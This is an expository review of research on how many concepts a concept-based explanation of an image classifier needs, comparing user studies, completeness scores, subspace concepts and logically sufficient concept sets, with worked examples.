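The number people usually quote is seven. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, argued that the spans of immediate memory and of judgement severely limit how much information people can take in. The memory span for unrelated digits is about seven. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", and he pointed out that people stretch the limit by grouping items into larger chunks.

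The psychologist Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates this with the string 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but four familiar groups. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, Cowan's figure of four, give or take one, applies when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse the words recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

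The limit also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. A concept called "stripes" is probably more like a concrete word, while an unnamed cluster of image crops may be more like a shaded cube. If so, people could remember more named concepts than unnamed ones, and no single limit would apply to both.

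These experiments remove the items before testing people on them, whereas a list of concepts stays on the screen, where the reader can look at it again. Memory limits therefore don't restrict how many concepts someone can read. They matter more when a reader has to weigh several concepts against one another or apply the explanation to a new image without the list. Even then, a reader could treat flank stripes, leg stripes and a striped mane as one chunk. Working memory is a good reason to keep explanations short, but it doesn't justify a particular number, such as the ten heatmaps that Kondapaneni and colleagues chose partly on these grounds.

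### The study behind the figure of 32

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* directly tests the length of the concept list. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw a photograph of a scene and a list of concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. A program used these answers to update the scores of four possible classes, where each score was a weighted sum of the concepts. The participant then guessed which class the network had predicted.

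The researchers used only photographs for which the correct answers would give the network's class the highest score, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would get the right class. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each class.

| Explanation | Participants | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Network's class identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
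| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The group with 32 concepts was larger because each person in it saw five photographs instead of ten. According to the supplement to *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, the full set took too long and was overwhelming.

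In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. Bar charts showed how often each explanation matched the network's prediction. Sixteen was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. Some participants wanted as few concepts as possible, some wanted the most accurate explanation, and others stopped where extra concepts added little accuracy.

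These preferences give some support to the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues propose, since 94% of participants chose 32 or fewer. But the options doubled at each step, so the data can't distinguish a limit of 32 from one of 50. They could equally support a limit of 16, since 73% of participants chose 16 or fewer.

The first part of the study gives no evidence of a threshold at 32 concepts. That was the longest list tested, and recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32. Length may not be the only cause of the fall, because the researchers made the longer lists by relaxing a penalty on the number of concepts, which may have let in smaller or less obvious things. If the same share of each list was present in the photographs, people with 32 concepts still recognised about three times as many as people with 8, despite the lower percentage.

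The longer lists did not make people worse at identifying the network's class. A program added up each class's score from the participants' answers, and accuracy was measured on the class with the highest score. Participants therefore never had to weigh 32 contributions in their heads, which is where a memory limit would have mattered most. The study mainly measures how well and how quickly people spot things in photographs.

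The comparison with example photographs is also unclear. The gap between 64.8% and 60.0% is smaller than its standard error, which is about 8 percentage points if the published spreads are between participants, so the concepts may have helped a little or not at all.

The 32 concepts also formed a single list for all four classes, and each class could have relied on only part of it, so 32 is not a count per class. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists than these participants did. Still, checking 32 concepts took more than twice as long as checking 8 and brought no measurable gain in this task.

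### Whether short explanations help people

Other studies with people compare methods, so they provide more evidence about whether concepts help than about how many to show. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. Utility is their average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen the images and answers but no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

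| Task | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with CRAFT | Utility of CRAFT | Utility of ACE | Best heatmap method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 94.5% | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Kinds of leaf | 75.2% | 86.1% | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 52.2% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The husky and wolf classifier had a bias for participants to discover, and CRAFT's concepts made the classifier almost completely predictable to them. Part of that gain came from heatmaps showing where each concept appeared, but the concepts alone still had a utility of 1.38, higher than the best heatmap method. For the leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than the best heatmaps.

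None of the methods helped with the fox task. It was meant to involve complicated failures, and a few concepts may not be enough to describe those. But the CRAFT group had only 22 people, so its score of 0.87 is weak evidence that the concepts did harm.

Fel and colleagues let participants look back at the training examples while making predictions, to keep memory from affecting the results. This made the comparison between methods fairer, but it also means that the experiment provides little evidence about how many concepts people can remember.

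Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept the number of concepts constant and still found large differences between methods. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts images into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects, and groups the pieces by the classifier's activations. The average number of pieces per image sets the number of groups. Forty-one participants saw an image with one region highlighted and matched the region to one of five concepts from the same class. For every method, the researchers drew the five at random from the ten most influential concepts.

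Participants correctly matched 70.24% of HU-MCD's concepts, compared with 42.93% for ACE and 31.22% for MCD, the method that HU-MCD adapts. Random guessing would give about 20%. Participants called more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's (50.34% against 45.66%) but matched fewer of them correctly. The researchers explain that MCD's concepts for a class were often very similar, so people could recognise each one but not tell them apart. Limiting the number of concepts does not prevent this overlap, and five overlapping concepts give a reader less information than five distinct ones.

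*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a similar study in which 72 people looked for the odd image out, matched images to concepts and named the concepts. Tests like these show whether people understand individual concepts, but not whether someone who understands ten concepts can use them all together.

### Six crops that add up to a class

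The argument for short lists also assumes that a class has only a few main cues. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, tested something close to this on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take up to 60 images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Compute the activations at a chosen layer, discard the places in the grid that count against the class, and weight the others by how much they support it.
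3. Factorise the result with NMF into six concept vectors.
4. For each vector, search 50,000 images for the crop whose activations point most nearly in the same direction.
5. Stack the six crops into one image and give it to the network.

When the vectors came from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the network assigned the collage to the intended class for 94.1% of classes, compared with 92.5% for a ResNet-34.

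A crop from a photograph of a basketball may contain the ball itself, so success with such crops is weak evidence about the concepts. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore repeated the test using only crops from images that the network had assigned to other classes. The ResNet-50 still assigned the collages to the intended class for 71.0% of the classes. The basketball collage, for example, combined crops from images that the network had labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball.

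| Network | Layer | Any crops | Only crops from images assigned to other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Last convolutional | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Last convolutional | 92.5% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading changes to images | Last convolutional | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Earlier | 56.3% | 30.0% |

The harder version is good evidence that six concepts can capture enough of a class to produce its label, since a random guess would be right one time in a thousand. The lower scores at the earlier layer don't necessarily mean that a class needs more concepts there. Those crops were also smaller, at 32 by 32 pixels instead of 74 by 74, so they showed less of what surrounded the concept.

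Every test used six concepts, so three might have worked as well. In some collages, a single crop may have accounted for most of the result. The test also doesn't show that the network relies only on these six concepts in ordinary photographs, because a collage of striking crops can produce a label that the network would normally reach using other cues as well.

A handful of general concepts can fail to distinguish similar classes. The collage for "Alaskan malamute" got a probability of only 0.14 for that class, compared with 0.37 for "Eskimo dog" and 0.16 for "Siberian husky". Its six concepts seemed to describe a generic dog of that type. Herdt and Otero Baguer then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of malamutes from those of huskies and used it in place of the original weighting in step 2. The six new crops raised the malamute probability to 0.50, but they were selected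 for the narrower task of telling malamutes from huskies. Explaining how the network separates malamutes from several similar breeds may require a different handful of concepts for each comparison, and the total could become quite large.

### What a short list gives up

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, turn the conflict between readability and faithfulness into an optimisation problem. The user sets the number of concepts $K$, and the program looks for the $K$ labelled concepts that best reproduce the network's output. With $h$ and $g$ as the two parts of the network and $x$ as an image, one version of the problem is

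$$\min_{q,\,r,\,S}\;\; \lambda_1 \sum_x \big\lVert\, g(h(x)) - r\big(S\,q(h(x))\big) \big\rVert \;+\; \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$$

Here $q$ turns the activations into a score for every labelled concept, $S$ keeps $K$ of those scores and sets the rest to zero, and $r$ computes the class scores from what remains. The first term measures how far these class scores are from the network's. The second, $L_{\text{align}}$, penalises concept scores that disagree with the labels, so that the score for "bed" reflects whether the image is labelled as containing a bed. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the two terms.

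Trying every possible set of $K$ concepts would take far too long, so UFO starts with all the concepts and penalizes the weights of all but the $K$ most heavily weighted. The penalty grows during training until the penalized weights reach zero.

As with reconstruction error, the best possible match on the images used for fitting can't get worse as $K$ grows. But the main experiments don't measure how much each extra concept helps. They fix $K$ at 16 for telling indoor from outdoor scenes and at 32 for finer distinctions, based on the earlier study with people. Instead, they vary whether each concept is represented as an unrestricted number, a probability, or a yes or no taken from the labels.

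Yes-or-no concepts are easier to read but less faithful. When the explanation had to match all the class scores, replacing unrestricted numbers with yes-or-no concepts raised the average distance from the network's output from 0.93 to 4.20 for indoor and outdoor scenes, from 1.26 to 2.95 for 16 groups of scenes, and from 2.20 to 4.12 for individual scenes. The pattern did not always hold when the explanation only had to match the predicted label. For indoor and outdoor scenes, yes-or-no concepts came closer to the network's scores than unrestricted numbers did (7.13 against 15.08). These figures show that making an explanation more readable can make it less faithful, but they don't measure the effect of each added concept and so can't justify a particular $K$.

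The UFO experiments also raise doubts about whether a class has one clear set of main cues. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important concepts for each scene across six versions of the objective. For individual scenes, a typical pair of versions shared only one of the ten. Some of this disagreement arose because the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for each way of expressing them, so the candidates were not the same for all versions. But the lists also differed when the candidates were the same. With yes-or-no concepts, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match all the scores, with "building" counting against the class. When it only had to match the label, the top three were cap, buffet and saucepan. Both lists are equally easy to take in, but the second makes little sense as a description of bedrooms.

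### Short lists that are wrong

The bedroom lists illustrate the main objection to a handful of concepts, which is that a short explanation can be easy to read but wrong. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) measured how often this happens in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts before the class. They used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour. One model used about 6 attributes per image, but only 18% were correct, so a typical list had one correct entry. Another used about 12, of which 53% were correct, and it also classified the birds more accurately (69.6% against 58.7%).

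This comparison is between models trained differently. Within a given model, shorter lists were generally more accurate, because the remaining concepts tended to be the ones most likely to be right. So cutting a list can improve it, but a list's length is a poor indicator of its quality.

Panousis and Marcos also come closest to testing how an explanation's length affects people. They showed 50 participants the concepts that various models had used for an image, with each concept's contribution, and asked whether the model had classified the image correctly. Across the models, average trust correlated strongly with the share of correct concepts (0.94). It correlated less strongly with how few concepts a model used (0.63) and negatively with the models' actual accuracy (−0.47), but both of these correlations could have been chance.

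Judging by the p-values, these correlations rest on only eight models. Panousis and Marcos conclude that the number of concepts has no effect of its own on trust, because including it alongside their Clarity score did not improve the prediction of trust. But the Clarity score already combines the number of concepts with their correctness and the model's accuracy, so it would account for most of any effect. The results suggest that people care more about whether the concepts are correct than about how few there are, but they don't rule out that shorter lists help.

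People can also trust concepts too much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw a model's concepts but could not correct them agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could correct the concepts and see how the prediction changed agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time and made more accurate decisions than the first group.

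The best answer to the objection is probably that a person can check a short list. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study checked 8 concepts in about 17 seconds. But they could tell from the photograph only whether a concept was present, not whether the network used it or how much the list left out.

An explanation can at least show how much it leaves out. HU-MCD assigns whatever its concepts don't cover to a remainder, so that the concepts' contributions and the remainder add up to the full score. In an example from Grobrügge and colleagues, the four largest concept contributions are 0.17, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05, and all the concepts together reach 0.66 out of 1. A reader who saw only the top four would miss more than half of the full score.

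When the final layer is linear, the remainder also shows whether a short list of concepts is enough to account for the label. In the zebra example, a list of stripes, legs and mane could end with a line for "everything else". That line adds 0.6 to both classes, so the reader can ignore it. If it added 2 points more to horse than to zebra, it would reverse zebra's 1.75-point lead, and the list would need at least one more concept.

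## The case for enough concepts to reproduce the model

A line for "everything else" shows how much of a class's score a short list of concepts leaves out. On the completeness view, the analyst should keep adding concepts until they are enough to recover the model's output, and the explanation is unfinished while that line is large. A list can be insufficient even if every concept on it is important. Suppose an explanation says that a classifier recognises cartons by their flaps, edges and printing, but these three concepts recover only half of its output. The other half could depend on anything, including a watermark, and an auditor who stopped at three concepts wouldn't discover it.

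### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure completeness by asking how accurate the classifier would still be if it had only the concepts to work with. In the final version of their score, they compute how strongly each of the $m$ concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ matches the activations at each place in the image, and set weak matches to zero. Call the result $q(x)$. A learned function $r$ turns these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the network, which stays as it was, produces a label $\hat y$ from them. The score is

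$$\eta(v_1, \dots, v_m) = \frac{\max_r P\big[\hat y(r(q(x))) = y\big] - a_0}{P\big[\hat y(h(x)) = y\big] - a_0}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $h(x)$ holds the original activations, $P$ is the share of test images for which the label is right, and $a_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A set of concepts scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it preserves the network's full accuracy. For a classifier with 50 equally common classes and 90% accuracy, concepts that allowed 81% accuracy would score (0.81 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.90.

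Yeh and colleagues use XOR, a rule that can depend on every concept, to show how a set of concepts can be insufficient. With three concepts, the XOR is "yes" if an odd number are present. If each concept appears in half of the images, independently of the others, knowing whether two of them are present leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely. A set missing one concept therefore scores 0, and adding that concept raises the score to 1.

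One reviewer of the final version, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, found this example more pathological than typical, since a subset of concepts usually carries partial information. That seems right for the last layer of an image classifier, which adds up contributions. The reviewer also worried that a search for concepts could struggle in such a case, because there would be no sign of progress until it had found every concept.

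The score has two weaknesses as a measure of whether concepts reproduce the model. First, it compares accuracy, so concepts can score 1 even when the predictions made from them differ from the network's. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on as many as 20% if their mistakes fall on different images. Second, if the function $r$ is flexible enough, much of the score can come from $r$ rather than from the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja found that earlier measures of faithfulness do not fall steadily as an explanation becomes more random.

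A second reviewer pointed out that the score depends on the form of $r$, the threshold for weak matches and the layer. Yeh and colleagues had chosen the layer by working backwards from the prediction until they reached one "that the user is happy with". Their reply satisfied the reviewer, but anyone who quotes a completeness score still has to say how they chose all three.

### Finding complete concepts and dividing the credit

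Completeness alone doesn't favor recognisable concepts. In the first version of the score, $r$ was a fixed projection onto the concept vectors, so only the space they spanned mattered. Five vectors for recognisable things and five meaningless mixtures of the same vectors would have scored exactly the same. When Yeh and colleagues search for concepts, they therefore add two terms to the objective:

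$$\max_{v_1, \dots, v_m,\, r} \;\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p_y(r(q(x)))\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{mK} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{a \in T_k} a \cdot v_k \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} v_j \cdot v_k$$

The first term rewards a high probability $p_y$ for the correct label when the network has only the concepts. In the second term, $T_k$ holds the activations of the $K$ image patches that best match concept $k$. Raising this term makes these patches resemble the concept closely, so that people can understand it from pictures. The third term pushes the concept vectors apart. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the last two terms, and Yeh and colleagues advise making them as large as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95.

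They then divide the completeness score among the concepts, using an importance score that they call ConceptSHAP. It is the Shapley value of a concept, with completeness as the quantity to share out:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m - |S| - 1)!\,|S|!}{m!} \big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

$C$ is the full set of concepts and $S$ runs over every subset without concept $i$. The fraction weights the subsets so that $\phi_i$ equals the average gain from adding concept $i$ over all possible orders of adding the concepts one by one.

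In an invented example, a class has three concepts: flank stripes, leg stripes and mane. The two kinds of stripes carry the same information, so each scores 0.6 alone and both together still score 0.6. The mane scores 0.2 alone and 0.9 with either or both kinds of stripes.

| Order of adding | Gain from flank stripes | Gain from leg stripes | Gain from mane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flank, legs, mane | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
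| Flank, mane, legs | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Legs, flank, mane | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Legs, mane, flank | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mane, flank, legs | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mane, legs, flank | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.267 |

The averages add up to 0.9, the score of the full set. Interchangeable concepts get equal credit, and a concept that never changes the score gets none. Yeh and colleagues show that the Shapley value is the only rule with these properties that is also additive, meaning that if two completeness scores are added together, each concept's credit is the sum of its credits under the two scores.

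But duplicate concepts lower each other's scores. With one stripes concept, stripes would score 0.65 and the mane 0.25. With three copies, each would score about 0.21 and the mane 0.275, so the mane would rank first. An analyst who then dropped every concept below 0.25 would lose the stripes altogether. It is therefore important to remove duplicates before computing the scores.

### Fifteen shapes and fifty animals

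Yeh and colleagues first tested the method on drawn images for which they knew the right concepts. Each image contained a random selection of 15 shapes in random colours, but only five of the shapes affected the labels. The network predicted 15 yes-or-no labels based on those five, such as whether exactly one of two shapes was present, with 99.9% accuracy.

Twenty graduate students looked at the ten image patches closest to each discovered concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. With Yeh and colleagues' method, the students identified all five relevant shapes every time. They identified an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 or fewer with two versions of ACE, which tended to return the same shape more than once.

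This result is good evidence that the completeness term helps find concepts that matter to the prediction. PCA and k-means don't use the prediction, and ACE uses it, through TCAV scores, only to choose among clusters it has already formed. The researchers asked every method for exactly five concepts, so the result is not evidence that the method finds the right number. The task also suited a completeness-based method unusually well, because five of the 15 questions involved an XOR.

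The experiment on photographs used a classifier that identifies 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. Of the original 70 concepts, 17 had vectors nearly identical to another concept's, despite the term that pushes concepts apart. Removing them left 53.

All 50 classes share those 53 concepts. A grass texture mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large round eyes mattered for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Another head shape mattered for bobcats, lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas. A class may therefore depend on many of the 53, and the total would probably grow much more slowly than the number of classes. A version of the completeness score restricted to images of one class shows which concepts that class relies on. Yeh and colleagues use it to display the top three for each animal, but they present three as a matter of layout, not as an estimate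 of how many concepts a class needs.

They also plotted completeness against the number of concepts for both sets of images. Their method scored highest, and much higher than the same method without the completeness term, but some lead was likely because it was the only one that optimised this score. As with reconstruction error, extra concepts can't lower the best achievable score, so the curve has no peak to mark the right number and the analyst has to decide what score is high enough. Very few concepts can be enough when there is little to distinguish. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97.

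### Concepts with more than one direction

A concept vector is a single direction, but the network's response to something like fur may vary along several directions at once. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore let a concept be a whole subspace. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the activations at many places in many images, and group them with the subspace clustering used for the police vans, in which activations belong together if they help to build one another.
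2. Run PCA on each group and keep as many directions as the group's variation seems to need. These directions span the concept.
3. Put everything perpendicular to all the concepts into a remainder.

The average activations $\bar a$ of any image then split into one part per concept and a remainder, $\bar a = \bar a^{(1)} + \dots + \bar a^{(n)} + \bar a^{\perp}$. If only averaging and a weighted sum follow, the logit splits in the same way:

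$$s_c = b_c + w_c \cdot \bar a^{(1)} + \dots + w_c \cdot \bar a^{(n)} + w_c \cdot \bar a^{\perp}$$

where $w_c$ holds the weights of class $c$. This sum is exact however few concepts there are, since the remainder makes up any difference. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore measure completeness by how much of the class's weight vector lies within the concepts:

$$\eta_c = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_c^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert w_c \rVert^2}$$

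Here $w_c^{\perp}$ is the part of the weights perpendicular to every concept. The small factorisation example had three channels (edges, texture and green) with zebra weights of 3, 1 and 0. With the stripes vector (2, 1, 0) as the only concept, $w_c^{\perp}$ is (0.2, −0.4, 0) and the score is 1 − 0.2/10 = 0.98. Stripes contribute 7.7 to the logit and the remainder −0.2, which gives the correct total of 7.5. Adding grass as a second concept raises the score only to 0.982.

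This score needs no labels and no learned function, but it ignores how often a direction is active. Half of the weight vector could lie in directions that hardly vary in real photographs, and leaving that half out would then do little harm.

Vielhaben and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes to count how many concepts each method needed to reach a score of 0.5. The last column is the product of the two averages, so it is only approximate.

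| Method | Concepts per class | Directions per concept | Directions in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 210 |
| MCD with k-means clustering | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 200 |
| ICE with PCA | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 |

For one image of a police van, MCD's five concepts looked like windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most of the class logit, and only the remainder lowered it.

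The number of concepts a class needs also depends on how the network was trained. Vielhaben and colleagues compared this ResNet-50 with an older one that had the same structure but simpler training. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", the older network scored 0.89 and the newer one 0.49. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts in the newer network covered less of the weights than three did in the older one, although the networks' accuracies on these classes are close (84% and 80%).

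Grobrügge and colleagues kept this arithmetic in HU-MCD but changed how the groups form. MCD forms them from the squares of a coarse grid, which may cut across objects. HU-MCD uses regions that the Segment Anything Model outlines in 400 images per class, ignoring any that cover less than 1% of the image. For each region, it runs the image through the network with a mask and discards activations that come only from outside the region. This avoids the grey filling that ACE uses, which can itself affect the prediction. The mask takes effect only after the first layer, so that the network still receives a narrow band around the outline and can recognise the shape of, say, a tyre.

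People matched HU-MCD's concepts far more often than MCD's. In tests on 500 images, hiding HU-MCD's top concepts also lowered accuracy faster than hiding those of MCD or ACE, and revealing them on a blank image restored accuracy about as well or better. However, the number of concepts depends on how many regions the program outlines in an average image, not on the completeness score.

### Whether wider concepts only hide the number

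The five concepts contain more directions in total than the 147, so the lower count overstates the saving. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single concept covering most of the space would reach any completeness score and explain nothing. They therefore also check that concepts are distinct and look at the images each one highlights. The k-means version had the fewest concepts, but these were so broad that they were hard to tell apart.

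Grouping directions into subspaces does reduce the number of terms needed to explain the logit itself. Each class has one weight vector, so within a subspace of 44 directions, only movement along a single direction changes that class's logit. Five subspaces and a remainder therefore contribute six numbers to the logit, however many dimensions each subspace has.

MCD chooses a concept's example images by how strongly the whole subspace responds, so the images can reflect all 44 directions, including those that make no difference to the class. Vielhaben and colleagues compared the map of where a concept is active with the map of where it adds to the logit and found an average correlation of 0.45. They consider this reassuring, but it also means that a reader who judges a concept by where it is active will often be wrong about which parts of the image raised the score.

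A wide concept can also hide opposing contributions. If one subspace covers a zebra's whole flank, stripes that add 4 points to the "zebra" score and a saddle that subtracts 2 appear as a single contribution of 2. Separate concepts would show that the saddle lowers the score.

*ConceptScope* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders, makes a related criticism of HU-MCD. It describes HU-MCD's typical concepts as coarse, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", whereas its own method separates commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, and even distinguishes landing from flying. Whether the coarser list is worse depends on the classifier. If the network treats military and commercial aircraft alike for the class in question, one concept is enough. If a military paint scheme lowers the score for "airliner", merging the two leaves out something a reader would want to know.

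### What reconstruction error guarantees

Most discovery methods try to rebuild the activations, while the completeness view cares about the output. Kůr and colleagues (2026) connect the two by comparing three errors, each a root mean square over images:

- The reconstruction error RE is the distance between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- The fidelity error FE is the distance between the network's class scores and those it computes from the rebuilt activations.
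- The model completeness error MCE is the smallest error in the class scores that any calculation could achieve from the concepts alone.

They prove that

$$\mathrm{MCE} \;\le\; \mathrm{FE} \;\le\; L \cdot \mathrm{RE}$$

The first inequality holds because rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network is one of the calculations that MCE allows. In the second, $L$ is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can stretch the distance between two sets of activations. These errors compare the concepts with the network's own outputs, while Yeh and colleagues' score compares them with the correct labels.

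Concepts that rebuild the activations perfectly are therefore complete, whatever method found them. Complete concepts need not rebuild the activations perfectly, because large errors in the activations can have little effect on the output. In the zebra example, suppose again that stripes are the only concept. The rebuilt activations lose nearly all trace of the lawn, and the reconstruction error is 4.43. With zebra weights of (3, 1, 0) and four places to average over, $L$ is $\sqrt{10}/\sqrt{4}$, or 1.58. This gives a bound of 7.0 on the error in the logit, but the actual error is only 0.2. Rebuilding these activations takes two concepts, although one is nearly enough for the zebra logit.

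The same gap appears in a real network. Kůr and colleagues applied five discovery methods to a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts shared across all ImageNet classes. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it after the last convolutional stage. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the final layer is insensitive, and after the convolutional stage, errors at different places in the image also partly cancelled out. Fitting new calculations to the concepts reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the network's own last layer already used them nearly as well as any alternative the researchers found.

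Although the bound is loose, the logit of the predicted class was still off by about 6 points, so the bound doesn't show that so few concepts were enough. The error is unsurprising when at most 50 concepts have to cover 1,000 classes. The comparison of ICE and CRAFT also showed that a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better predictions. Yeh and colleagues show that PCA, which minimises reconstruction error, also maximises completeness under strict conditions that real networks may not meet, such as the rest of the network preserving distances.

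For a single class at the last layer, one concept is enough to reproduce the logit if that concept is the class's own weight vector. The amount of it in an image determines the logit exactly, so both completeness scores for the logit would be perfect. But for the zebra class, the concept's strongest examples would be the images with the highest zebra logits, so the explanation would be circular. Completeness can show that a list of concepts is too short, but requiring more than one concept per class takes another criterion, such as that each concept be a recognisable part or property. In Yeh and colleagues' method, the terms weighted by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ provide this criterion, and making them stricter may increase the number of concepts needed to reach the same score.

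## The case for the smallest set that guarantees a prediction

Completeness describes how well a set of concepts works across many images, but concepts that work well on average may not explain why a classifier gave one photograph its label. On the logical view, a list of concepts explains a prediction only if those concepts guarantee the label, whatever else the image contains. The number of concepts needed is then the size of the smallest such list, which can differ from one image to the next.

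*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of how a shorter list can mislead. A classifier tells emperor penguins from royal penguins by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, called prototypes. One photograph matches the prototype for a royal beak with a strength of 8 and no other prototype above 3. The classifier labels it a royal penguin, by a score of 115 to 47, and the explanation is the royal beak. But another photograph could match the royal beak just as strongly and also match an emperor's beak (6) and yellow neck patch (7). The explanation would be the same, but the label would be emperor penguin, by 137 to 115.

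### Sufficient sets and prime implicants

A set of concepts is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the image guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other concepts take within their allowed range. The full list of concepts always qualifies, so the useful sets are those from which no concept can be removed without losing the guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) explains that the set is an implicant because it implies the classification, and prime because no smaller part of it does. A prime implicant that is true of the image being explained is also called an abductive explanation. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) brought the idea to classifiers by identifying features that, once fixed, let all the others change freely without affecting the classification.

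A prime implicant may not be the smallest sufficient set, just as removing concepts from a list one at a time may not produce the shortest sufficient list.

### The worst-case margin

In OPTIMUS-Prime, Hoarau and colleagues test a set by assuming the worst about every concept outside it. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $k$ a rival class and $S$ the set of fixed concepts. Write $\alpha_i$ for the amount of concept $i$ in the image and $\Delta_i = w_{i,c} - w_{i,k}$ for the difference between its weights for the two classes. If a free concept can take any value from 0 to $m$, the worst-case margin is

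$$\Gamma_k(S) = b_c - b_k + \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min_{0 \le v \le m} v\,\Delta_i$$

The set is sufficient if this margin is positive for every rival. The last sum is easy to compute because a free concept's worst value is always at one end of the range, 0 if the concept favors $c$ and $m$ if it favors the rival.

For the invented zebra photograph, let free concepts range from 0 to 2. Grass and sky cancel out, so only three concepts affect the margin over "horse".

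| Concepts held fixed | From stripes | From legs | From mane | Worst-case margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Stripes | 4 | −1.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Legs and mane | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| Stripes and legs | 4 | −0.75 | −3 | 0.25 |
| Stripes and mane | 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| All three | 4 | −0.75 | −1.5 | 1.75 |

Stripes alone kept the label when the other concepts were set to zero, but they don't guarantee it. With the same stripes and much stronger legs and mane, "horse" would win by half a point. Stripes and legs together do guarantee the label, as do stripes and mane. Removing a concept from either pair would break the guarantee, so this photograph has two minimal explanations, and the definition doesn't favor either.

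The mane is an odd entry in the list because it is evidence for "horse". Fixing it helps guarantee "zebra" only by ruling out an even stronger mane. A reader who takes the list as the reasons for "zebra" would therefore wrongly count the mane as one of them.

The smallest set also depends on the allowed range. If legs and mane could never exceed 1.5, stripes alone would guarantee the prediction. If legs and mane could reach 4, the guarantee would require all three concepts.

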